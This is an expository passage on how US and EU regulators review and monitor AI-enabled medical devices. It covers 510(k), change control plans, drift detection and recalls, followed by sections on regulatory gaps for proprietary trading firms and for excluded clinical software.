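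The September 2025 study of 691 devices used the FDA's public summaries. The summaries gave a sample size for 323 devices, with a median of 300. Only 127 summaries listed where the testing took place, with a median of four sites. For 53 devices, the summary reported at least some prospective data, which researchers collect for the test instead of taking from old records. Six devices had a randomised trial. Only 31 summaries gave the patients' demographics.

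The number of test sites matters because software trained in one hospital can do badly in another. Wu and colleagues showed this with models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. A model trained on data from a Maryland hospital had an AUC of about 0.84 there but only 0.645 on X-rays from a Boston hospital, a drop that testing only in Maryland would have missed.

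All these counts rely on public documents, and the FDA sees more than it publishes. In April 2026 it disclosed that, over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared for one type of computer-aided detection software. In each case the reasons included faults in the performance testing or its results, even though many of the companies had won authorisation for similar software before (Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). The FDA was defending its own work and described only one type of product, but this is good evidence that reviewers do more than check whether a product resembles an earlier one. They mainly check its accuracy on stored scans, which does not show whether patients do better.

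### Should 510(k) go?

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to examine the 510(k) process, and in July 2011 the institute recommended replacing it. Many early predicates were on sale before the 1976 law, and the FDA had never assessed their safety or effectiveness, so showing that a new product is equivalent to one of them proves little about whether it is safe or effective. The institute wanted a new system that would combine review before sale with monitoring afterwards. It also said it saw no public health crisis from unsafe devices. The FDA replied that it did not think 510(k) should be eliminated, and Congress kept it.

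Kim makes a stronger objection for AI. A machine-learned model is a statistical pattern drawn from data, so a reviewer can learn little about how it will behave from its resemblance to an older product in purpose and design. Kim proposes that the FDA regulate medical AI more like drugs, or create a new centre for it.

The best argument for keeping 510(k) is practical. By Kim's own count, the FDA clears about 750 devices of all kinds this way every quarter. A full trial for each would take years and cost more than many of the products could earn, and a program that measures a tumour's width hardly needs one. Reviewers can also ask for better data at the step that compares performance, without changing the law. This argument is convincing for modest updates to familiar software, but much weaker when the new product detects a different disease or serves a different user, as happened along the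 BriefCase chain.

Some companies want less review than 510(k) requires. In January 2021, the outgoing Trump administration's health officials proposed to exempt broad classes of AI software from it. The Biden administration dropped the plan after radiologists' groups opposed it, as AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software* reports. Harrison.ai later supported a petition covering four types of radiology software. The petition would have let a maker with one clearance sell further products of the same type without review, provided it monitored them in use and met some other conditions.

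The RSNA, the main US society of radiologists, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as small changes to old ones. The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, the agency said that one clearance does not show that a company can competently develop the next product. It also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily spot a program's errors. When a program flags a shadow on a mammogram, for example, a doctor often cannot tell whether the program is right without a biopsy.

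Harrison.ai's *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says regulation is why AI helps with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and points to a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. With such a shortage, slow review would do real harm. But the company sells this kind of software, and approval isn't the only obstacle to its use. A Canadian regulator quoted in Fierce Biotech's *How will regulators adapt to adaptive AI?* said that good products were going unused in Canada because hospitals were wary of them.

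### Software that changes after approval

A 510(k) covers the version of the program the FDA reviewed. The maker must submit a new one before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is an occasional burden for a machine designed to last ten years, but software makers often want to change their products every few weeks. A machine-learning model can need retraining just because hospitals have bought new scanners or started to see different patients.

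By late 2024 the FDA had authorised about 950 AI-enabled devices, but none that could keep learning on its own while in use. According to Fierce Biotech, Troy Tazbaz, then the agency's head of digital health, told an industry conference in Toronto that the rules dated from 1976 and were written for a very different type of product.

Makers of AI medical devices rarely report retraining them. Wu and colleagues grouped 567 FDA authorisations, issued up to mid-2023, into 416 distinct devices. They counted an update when a company obtained clearance for a new version with its own earlier AI device as the predicate. At least one update was found for 101 devices, but makers reported retraining only six of these on new data. The most common change, in 55 devices, was an added prediction task, such as finding fractures in ankles as well as wrists. The median time between successive authorisations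 was 17 months.

Probably more than six devices were retrained. The summaries for another 22 describe changes to the model only vaguely, and the method misses changes too minor to need a new clearance. Even so, Wu and colleagues are probably right that companies have more reason to pay for a new submission when it adds a feature they can sell.

Retraining a model for one hospital can also make it worse at another. When the researchers retrained their Maryland model on 5,000 X-rays from the Boston hospital, its AUC rose from 0.645 to 0.883 in Boston but fell to 0.691 in Maryland. A regulator that approves one version for the whole country has to choose between the original and the retrained model, while one that lets each hospital have its own version has many more to oversee.

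### The Pre-Cert pilot

The FDA first tried assessing the company instead of every version of its product. In 2017 it launched the Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot and chose nine companies, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche. The FDA would examine how a company designed, tested and monitored its software. If the company met the standard, its lower-risk products could reach the market after a shorter review, or none, and the company would share data on how the products performed in use.

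This would have brought device regulation much closer to the way financial regulators license a firm and then watch its conduct. But US device law requires the FDA to classify and review products, and in 2018 three senators questioned whether the agency had the authority to run the programme. The FDA had to test the idea within its existing routes, mainly de novo requests, so it had few products to learn from.

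The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022, concluding that it could not adopt the approach without new legislation, which Congress has not passed. The five years taught the FDA what its powers would not allow, but it could have found that out much sooner by asking Congress at the start. The FDA's refusal of the radiology petition in 2026 also suggests that the agency has become more reluctant to trust a company based on its record.

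### Approving changes in advance

The other approach was to keep reviewing products but approve some of their future changes at the same time. The FDA proposed this in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave it a clear legal basis in December 2022, three years and eight months later. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance for AI in December 2024, two years after the law, then updated the final guidance in August 2025.

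A company using this route submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the plan should have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company does not need a new submission for any change that follows it, but must keep records and tell users.

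One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. It must show that false alarms have clearly fallen and that sensitivity, the share of real emergencies the software detects, has not dropped by more than a set margin. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three percentage points. The retrained version passes the sensitivity test only if

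lower confidence limit of (new sensitivity − original sensitivity) > −3 points

In a large test, the new version detects 89.4% of emergencies, a drop of 0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +0.6. The lower limit is within the three-point margin, so the company can release the update if false alarms have also fallen. A smaller test might show the same drop with an interval from −3.9 to +2.7. The new version would then fail, because the data could not rule out a drop of more than three points.

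Suppose the company discovers that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. This might save lives, but the company would have to make a new submission before advertising the feature, because the plan did not mention prediction or include a method for testing it. A planned change also needs a new submission if the company departs from the protocol. In another FDA example, a maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains its model as planned, but has to test it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol.

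In the alarm example, each update is compared with the original device rather than the most recent version. This prevents small losses in quality from accumulating, as they can when each new device is compared with a more recent predicate. After ten updates, the software must still be within three percentage points of the 90% that the FDA first reviewed.

Fibresolve is one device with such a plan. It analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through a de novo request. Its maker, IMVARIA, later added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

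| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The plan allowed a margin of 10 points, which is generous for a test that finds fewer than half of cases, so version 2 passed easily. Version 2 identified only three more of the 83 patients and gave only three fewer false results among the other 217. IMVARIA's staff worked on the study. Its patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, so it can't show how either version performs on patients today. The plan let the company add a new kind of model and three new inputs without another submission, which shows how much freedom a PCCP can give.

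Few companies have used predetermined change control plans so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that the researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was holding companies back. Some of the period predates the final guidance, which probably explains part of the low figure.

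Use of predetermined change control plans is growing, at least in radiology. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* found 34 radiology devices with these plans by April 2026, 22 of which were cleared in 2025. But none of the public summaries described continuous performance monitoring or specified how far performance would have to fall to trigger retraining. The full plans may contain both, but a hospital that buys the software has no way to check.

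A PCCP permits retraining but doesn't generally require a company to retrain a model whose accuracy is slipping. Because the company must describe its changes in advance, the approach suits narrow programs with a measurable task. Writing a plan for a general-purpose chatbot would be far harder, which is one of the problems behind the FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI.

### Changes under European law

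European device law has no predicate route like 510(k). The maker must provide clinical evidence for its own product, although it can use data from an equivalent device under strict conditions. It must also go back to its notified body before making a substantial change. The maker, using its own procedures, and the notified body largely decide what counts as substantial.

The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules for AI in devices that a notified body must assess. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment unless the maker defined the change in advance and documented it during the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* compares this exception to a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) but notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the advance description must be. "Substantial modification" also has no direct equivalent in device law, so a maker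 could face two different tests for the same update.

These duties do not yet apply to devices. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2027, but the digital omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, moved it to 2 August 2028. The Commission had also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements as part of its plan to simplify device law. In principle, European makers can therefore plan changes in advance, but they have less practical guidance than American makers on how to do it.

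## Finding failures after medical software is in use

The tests that support a clearance mostly use stored scans, so some faults appear only once hospitals start using the product. The FDA relies mainly on people to notice and report these faults. People usually notice a breathing tube that blocks or a blanket that burns, but they are much less likely to notice a program that misses a few more tumours than it used to.

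### One missed tumour

Suppose a hospital uses a program that marks possible lung tumours on chest scans and finds 90% of tumours. In March it fails to mark a small one. The radiologist, who has a long queue and sees no mark, reads the scan as normal. Nobody notices the error until the following January, when the patient comes back with a cough and a new scan shows a large tumour. A second radiologist then finds the small tumour on the March scan.

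The second radiologist now knows about the miss but has little reason to blame the software. US rules define a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or perform as intended. A program that finds 90% of tumours misses one in ten even when it is working as intended, so a single miss doesn't show whether the detection rate has fallen to 80%. The first radiologist was also responsible for reading the scan, so the hospital will probably attribute the miss to human error.

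If hospital staff do suspect the program, the law may not require them to tell anyone. Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but can choose whether to report malfunctions. Individual doctors and patients don't have to report any of these.

The maker then decides whether the event meets the legal test. If it does, the maker files a report in the FDA's public database, MAUDE. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal agencies for Congress, reports that FDA staff receive 2 to 4 million reports a year about all devices. The American Hospital Association (AHA) pointed out in a letter to the FDA that the reporting form has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths but no details on risks specific to AI. A reviewer can't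 tell from a report of one missed tumour whether the program is getting worse.

The last step is a recall, which in device law can mean correcting a product as well as removing it, so a software patch can count. A maker that corrects a device to reduce a health risk must tell the FDA within 10 working days. From October 2019 to September 2024, makers recalled 3,934 devices. GAO found that the makers had identified the problem themselves in 96% of cases, and FDA staff identified it in nearly all the rest.

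The reporting system can catch physical faults. In 2022 FDA staff noticed reports that a silicone breathing tube could block a patient's airway, and wrote to hospitals. The maker issued a safety notice two days later, but did not tell customers to stop using the tube until July 2024, after 77 complaints. Makers also sometimes fail to report harm. In 2023 an FDA inspector discovered that a warming blanket had burned patients and that its maker had not reported the burns. The maker began a recall in December 2024. In both cases somebody at the bedside could see the harm and connect it to the device, whereas a patient feels nothing at the time if software fails to mark a tumour.

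### How slowly drift comes to light

Performance drift is a change in how well a program works as its surroundings change, even if the program itself stays the same. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) lists changes in clinical practice, patients and input data among the causes.

Drift is hard to measure. Suppose a hospital scans 500 patients a month, of whom 10 have lung cancer on average. The program finds 90% of the cancers, so it misses an average of one a month. Then the hospital replaces its scanner, the new images look slightly different, and the program finds only 80%. It now misses an average of two a month.

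Two misses in a month would not alarm anyone. Even at 90% sensitivity, chance alone would produce two or more in about one month in four. A reviewer who wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, needs roughly this many confirmed cancers:

cancers needed ≈ [(1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) ÷ (*p* − *q*)]²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity and *q* is the true one. If sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the answer is about 69 cancers, which this hospital takes seven months to see.

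| Sensitivity after the change | Missed cancers per 1,000 patients | Cancers needed to detect the fall | Time at this hospital | Extra missed cancers by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (no change) | 2 | – | – | – |
| 80% | 4 | 69 | 7 months | 7 |
| 85% | 3 | 252 | 2 years 1 month | 13 |
| 87% | 2.6 | 670 | 5 years 7 months | 20 |

A smaller drop in the share of cases that software catches does more damage before anyone can detect it. Halving the drop halves the rate of extra misses but roughly quadruples the number of cases a reviewer needs, so about twice as many extra misses occur before the drop is detected.

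These times are also optimistic, because they assume the reviewer learns of every cancer immediately. A missed tumour may be discovered a year later, perhaps at another hospital. Pooling data from many hospitals helps if they all have the same problem. But if only one of 20 hospitals has replaced its scanner, and sensitivity there falls from 90% to 80%, the average across all 20 falls only to 89.5%.

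A hospital could instead monitor the images going into the program and the marks coming out, without waiting for diagnoses. FDA researchers are developing tools for both, according to the agency's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring*. A check on the images could detect the new scanner on its first day, although it could not show whether accuracy had fallen. Counting marks would be less useful here because, if the program also raises about 29 false alarms a month, the total falls only from about 38 to 37.

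### What doctors and patients have reported

Reuters reporters searched the FDA's database for devices on the agency's list of AI products and found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026). At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

That is a very small number, given that the FDA would have received more than 9 million reports in that time, even at the lower end of its staff's estimate. The roughly 1,350 AI products on its list make up about 0.7% of the 190,000 devices in use in the United States, but they account for less than 0.02% of the reports. This is partly because many AI products are new, and a program that reads scans can't break inside a patient as an implant can. But the share of reports would also be low if AI products were failing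 often and nobody noticed.

The most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. It drew reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in about three years on the market without AI. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. Since then the FDA has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured. Most of the injury reports allege that the system showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

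Two patients who had strokes after damage to a major artery are suing. One lawsuit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there was "no credible evidence" that the system or its AI had caused any injury.

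The jump in reports justifies an investigation, but it doesn't show that AI caused the injuries. The FDA's database does not record how often surgeons use a device. If they had used TruDi in 1,000 operations before the change and 12,500 after it, the same rate of reports per operation would have produced eight reports before and 100 after. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one incident. The same surgeon, who had been a paid consultant to Acclarent, operated on both stroke patients, so the two cases are weaker evidence about the software than two from different surgeons would be.

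Makers dispute less serious reports as well. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the other reports to how the data was displayed but declined to explain every incident fully. Medtronic may well be right, but outsiders can't check its conclusions without the recordings.

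A June 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound images during pregnancy, was labelling parts of the fetus wrongly. Samsung Medison, which owns the product, replied that the report did not indicate any safety issue and that the FDA had not asked for any action. A wrong label is visible on the screen, and the reports Reuters describes mostly concern errors that somebody could see on a display or during an operation, as one would expect from a system that depends on people noticing them.

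### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recalls are better evidence than individual reports, because the maker has accepted that something needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched the 950 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list in November 2024 to the agency's recall records. They linked 60 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls, counting each combination of device and recall number separately. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls.

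The most widely noticed figure was that 43% of the AI device recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Makers recalled 3.4% of all the AI devices in their first year. The comparison with 510(k) devices makes AI look worse than it should, because many AI devices had only just reached the market, and a device on sale for 18 months can't yet have a recall in its fourth year.

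Using a method that accounts for devices that are new to the market, Lee and colleagues also estimated that 96.6% of devices had no recall after one year, 93.5% after three years and 91.8% after five. About 3.4% of devices therefore had their first recall in year one, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years. So recalls do come early, but less so than the 43% suggests.

They also found that devices whose FDA summaries reported no clinical validation before clearance had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the year of clearance and the medical specialty. If makers recalled 4% of devices with reported validation, for example, that ratio would mean they recalled about 10% of the others.

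The link could have other causes. A maker that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in its engineering. Of the 182 recalls, 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards, which more testing of an algorithm would not have prevented. The true link could also be stronger than the estimate, because a maker that never measures its program's accuracy is less likely to discover a reason to recall it.

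A newer study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), is less conclusive. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them, half within 458 days. Devices with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with published studies, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. The researchers still describe missing evidence as associated with a higher chance of recall, a stronger claim than their interval supports.

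Their analysis also suggests that how people use a device matters. Devices with reports of incorrect use had about 3.3 times the recall rate of other devices, although this estimate was very uncertain too (0.97 to 10.71). Tests on stored scans can't reveal that kind of problem, because no doctor in those tests is using the program to treat a patient.

Lee and colleagues found an even larger difference between publicly traded companies and other companies. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and nearly 99% of the recalled units. The researchers suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too soon. A simpler explanation, at least as likely, is that a product in thousands of hospitals has more users who might notice a fault, and a large company has more staff to handle complaints.

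A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. The researchers took both the device list and the recall records from the FDA's website, so the department could have checked the numbers.

More than half of the recalls, 108 of 182, were still open when the study ended. The FDA often closes a recall long after the maker has finished its work, so an open recall doesn't necessarily mean that hospitals were still using a faulty product. GAO found that the agency missed its three-month target for closing recalls in 74% of cases, which officials attributed to a staff shortage. For the most serious class of recall, the FDA took an average of 263 business days to close the file after the maker had finished.

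There is a bigger gap in the opposite direction, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that makers had not labelled as recalls. If a company finds a loss of accuracy and corrects it in a routine update, without judging it a health risk, the problem may not appear in any of these figures.

### Powers the FDA has and seldom uses

The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times since Congress gave it the power in 1990, and not once since 1992. The four products were a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution. In the five years GAO examined, the agency formally requested only one recall, from a company selling diagnostic devices that the FDA had not approved. The company began the recall nine months after the FDA first asked it, in a warning letter, to remove the devices.

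The FDA's power to order recalls can be effective even when unused, since most makers would rather recall a product themselves than be ordered to. But the FDA has to find a serious hazard before it can threaten to order a recall. It also lacks control over how a voluntary recall proceeds. Officials told GAO that they can recommend changes to a maker's plan for notifying hospitals, for example, but have no legal authority to require them. GAO recommended that the department assess whether the FDA needs that authority, and the department said it was considering the idea.

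Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the more useful power for detecting drift. It lets the FDA require a manufacturer to collect and analyse data on a device already on the market. It applies only to some class II and III devices, such as those whose failure would probably have serious consequences for health. The FDA can also require a follow-up study as a condition of premarket approval, but very few AI-enabled devices have gone through premarket approval.

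*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, proposes that the FDA inspect the performance of AI devices in use when there are objective concerns about the consistency of their output. This would be cheaper than monitoring every product and could work well for a case like TruDi, where a rise in reports gives the agency a reason to inspect. It would do little for the hospital with the new scanner, because nobody there would have a concern to raise until someone measured the program's accuracy.

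Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances, which would lapse unless the maker supplied data confirming that its product works. At present, a maker that collects no data faces no recall and keeps its clearance. A time limit would give makers a financial reason to collect data, although the FDA would need enough staff to judge it.

### Who should watch for drift?

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. It acknowledged that tests on old data are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asked which measures and data sources people used, what should trigger a closer look, and how doctors' use of a program affects its results. The FDA proposed no policy in the document and took replies until 1 December.

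More than 100 comments arrived, and MedTech Dive describes a clear split over who should do the work. AdvaMed, a trade group for device companies, said existing quality rules provided "robust mechanisms" and warned against new requirements that would duplicate them. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that "locked" models, which do not change on their own, may not need monitoring after sale, while models that keep learning might.

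That would exempt almost every AI device on the US market, since nearly all of them are locked. Drift also affects locked programs. The one in the invented hospital became less accurate because the scanner changed, and a program that could adapt to the new images might have stayed more accurate.

Hospitals wanted makers to do the monitoring. The American Hospital Association told the FDA that existing device rules do not yet fully account for bias, false output and drift, and asked for requirements ranging from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on a device's risk. It said small and rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor devices themselves. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring.

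Both sides have a practical point, but neither can monitor the software alone. The maker knows how the program works and can compare hospitals, while the hospital knows which patients later turned out to have cancer. Measuring sensitivity requires both, so a rule that assigned monitoring to makers would fail unless hospitals also had to share their patients' eventual diagnoses. Periodic retesting would help much more than the AHA's proposal to add AI-specific fields to adverse-event reports, which would be easy to adopt but would improve only the reports that somebody already had a reason to file.

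Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group, wrote that people experience a faulty AI device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Hardly any of this would count as a serious injury, so the present system would miss nearly all of it even if every hospital reported perfectly.

European law comes closer to covering drift because it requires makers to report trends as well as single events. They must report a statistically significant rise in non-serious incidents if it could significantly affect the balance between a device's benefits and risks. However, makers still need to receive enough information to see the trend.

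### The missing list of powers

FDA officials have said for years that new legal powers would help them regulate medical AI, but they have been slow to specify which ones. In January 2024, GAO's *Federal Regulation* (2024) recommended that the agency identify the changes it needed, document them and send them to Congress. The FDA agreed. That July, it said its proposals needed clearance from the White House budget office and it could not estimate how long that would take. In January 2026, it told GAO it was still evaluating which powers it might need. GAO lists the recommendation as partially addressed because the FDA described some of its needs in testimony to Congress in May 2024.

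According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress then gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of the agency's 2026 budget to assess its powers and report on any changes it needed to monitor the performance and safety of AI-enabled devices in use. The budget became law on 12 November 2025, so the report was due in February 2026.

No public sign of the report had appeared by June. The Congressional Research Service described the demand that month without mentioning a reply, and Legis1, a congressional news service, described the report as still to come, "whenever delivered". Agencies do not always publish such documents, so the FDA may have sent it to the committees privately.

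The delay matters more because the FDA now relies more on monitoring after sale, and Kim argues that the agency's record there is poor. In a discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA (2026) described several ways to monitor devices in proportion to their risk and asked for comments on them by 19 October. For now, American makers have no general duty to measure whether an AI-enabled device is still as accurate as when the FDA cleared it.

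## Traders and software outside the rules

Trading halts, risk limits and device reviews cover only the firms and programs that meet the legal definitions behind them. Lawmakers and regulators base those definitions on the businesses and products of the time, such as a broker on an exchange floor or a machine beside a hospital bed, and often don't update them as the business changes. Some very active traders and widely used medical programs have ended up outside the main rules, partly by accident and partly because Congress excluded them.

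### An exemption written for floor traders

US law requires a registered broker or dealer to join a national securities association, in practice FINRA, unless it trades only on exchanges it belongs to. In 1965 the SEC created an exemption, now Rule 15b9-1, for floor traders who did a little business elsewhere. A firm did not have to join if it belonged to an exchange, held no customer accounts and earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading away from its own exchanges. In 1976 the SEC stopped counting income from trades a firm made with its own money through another registered broker toward that limit.

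The change removed the limit for any firm that traded only for itself. Such a firm could earn $200 million a year on other exchanges without any of it counting toward the limit. This hardly mattered while floor traders only occasionally hedged elsewhere, but high-frequency firms trade almost everywhere at once. The SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023) counted 64 registered firms outside FINRA in April 2023, 18 of which belonged to more than ten exchanges. That month the 64 firms traded about $405 billion of shares off-exchange, meaning on private venues or directly with other firms. This was 5.6% of all off-exchange share trading, and one firm accounted for more than half of the group's total.

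The SEC and the exchanges had authority over these firms, and exchanges hired FINRA to do some of the monitoring. But FINRA had to apply each exchange's rules as that exchange interpreted them, and it had less freedom to decide what to investigate. Opponents of requiring FINRA membership argued that these arrangements were enough and that joining would cost too much. The SEC replied that neither the arrangements nor the Consolidated Audit Trail gave FINRA direct authority over the firms. That is a sound point about jurisdiction, but it doesn't show that the exempt firms behaved worse than FINRA's members.

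The SEC proposed ending the exemption for proprietary trading in March 2015, proposed it again in July 2022 and adopted the change in August 2023. Gensler (2023), then SEC chair, said in *Statement Regarding Exemption from National Securities Association Membership* that the agency had last meaningfully updated the rule 47 years earlier. Firms had until 6 September 2024 to comply, nearly nine and a half years after the first proposal. The SEC kept two narrow exemptions, one for orders that an exchange sends elsewhere and one for the share side of a combined share and option trade.

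### The Treasury market on 15 October 2014

The exchanges supervised part of the exempt firms' share trading, but no exchange supervised trading in US Treasuries, the government's bonds, because it takes place entirely off-exchange.

Between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. on 15 October 2014, the yield on the 10-year Treasury fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rebounded, with no obvious news to explain it. Bond prices move in the opposite direction to yields, so the price rose by roughly 1.4% and fell back. A move that size is ordinary for a share but extraordinary for one of the world's most heavily traded bonds. Staff from five US agencies published a joint report nine months later that found no single cause. Fast proprietary firms had done more than half of the trading on the main electronic markets.

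The controls that regulators introduced for shares after the 2010 crash would not have helped. Price bands don't apply to Treasuries, and a 1.4% move would not have reached even the 5% band used for the largest stocks. The Consolidated Audit Trail doesn't cover Treasuries either.

The more serious gap was that no regulator routinely received records of trades in the bonds themselves. FINRA began requiring its members to report these trades in July 2017, almost three years after the event, but it could not require reports from non-members. The SEC estimated that seven non-member firms traded over $6 trillion of Treasuries on the larger electronic platforms in 2022, or 3.67% of all the volume reported to FINRA. Regulators still received records of many of these trades, because the other party was a FINRA member and had to report them.

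### Who counts as a dealer?

The 2023 change affected only firms that had already registered with the SEC. Some hedge funds and fast trading firms had never registered, because US law requires "dealers" to register but not "traders", who buy and sell for themselves.

In February 2024 a divided SEC adopted a rule that would have moved this boundary. It treated a firm as a dealer if the firm's regular trading had the effect of providing liquidity, meaning that it gave others somebody to trade with. A firm that offered all day to buy a bond at $99.98 and sell it at $100.00, and earned its income from the two-cent difference, would probably have been a dealer under the rule. Venable's *Federal Judge Finds SEC Dealer Rule Outside Statutory Authority* (2024) explains that such firms would have had to register, join a self-regulatory organisation and follow federal securities rules.

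Hedge fund and cryptocurrency groups sued in Texas over the SEC's Treasury dealer rule. The funds said the rule was vague and expensive to follow, and that some of them might leave the Treasury market, making trading harder for everyone else (InvestmentNews' *Hedge funds win with Texas court decision scrapping SEC Treasury Dealer rule*). Their concern has some merit, since a market with fewer buyers is more prone to sudden swings.

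On 21 November 2024, the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas struck down the whole rule on other grounds, holding in its *Memorandum Opinion & Order* that the SEC had exceeded its authority. According to The Trade's *New SEC administration withdraws dealer rule appeal*, the court reasoned that Congress had understood dealers to have customers. The firm in the example has none, however much it trades. A firm can disrupt a market whether or not it has customers, though the court's reading of the 1934 law may be fair.

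The SEC appealed on 17 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and dropped the appeal a few weeks later under new leadership. It gave no reason, but Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Withdraws Appeal of Court Decision to Vacate Its Dealer Rules* (2025) notes that two commissioners who had opposed the rule now held senior roles, one as acting chair. The court's decision could also weaken the 2023 change a little, because a firm that trades only Treasuries for itself needs no exchange membership and could now argue that it need not register at all.

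### What Congress took out of device law

Congress deliberately created the main gap in the regulation of medical software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, it removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service lists software for hospital administration, encouraging a healthy lifestyle, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data and results.

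Congress also excluded some clinical decision support, software that gives health professionals information or advice about a patient. A program must meet four criteria to be excluded. The table applies them to two invented products. One lists suitable antibiotics for a patient, with the guideline behind each suggestion. The other recalculates a patient's risk of sepsis every few minutes from vital signs and blood tests, and alerts a nurse when the risk is high.

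| Test in the 2016 law | Antibiotic adviser | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from devices | Passes | Doubtful, because repeated readings can form a pattern |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Passes | Passes for single test results |
| Supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations | Passes | Failed under the FDA's 2022 guidance, which excluded risk scores and urgent alerts |
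| Lets the professional independently review the basis for the advice | Passes | Fails if the nurse cannot see how the program reached the score |

Failing one test is enough to make a program a device. So the antibiotic adviser needs no FDA review, while the sepsis alarm does.

The FDA has changed how it interprets the law, though the wording has stayed the same since 2016. In its final guidance of September 2022, it read the exclusion narrowly and so treated more software as devices. A program that gave a single specific recommendation would usually fail the third test. If a patient's allergies left only one suitable antibiotic, the adviser would become a device by recommending only that drug.

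In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its position and said it would not enforce device rules against a program that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, as long as the program passes the other tests. The change was sensible because the old reading gave makers a reason to add worse options to their advice. Urgent alarms for conditions such as sepsis still counted as devices, because staff have too little time to review the reasoning behind them.

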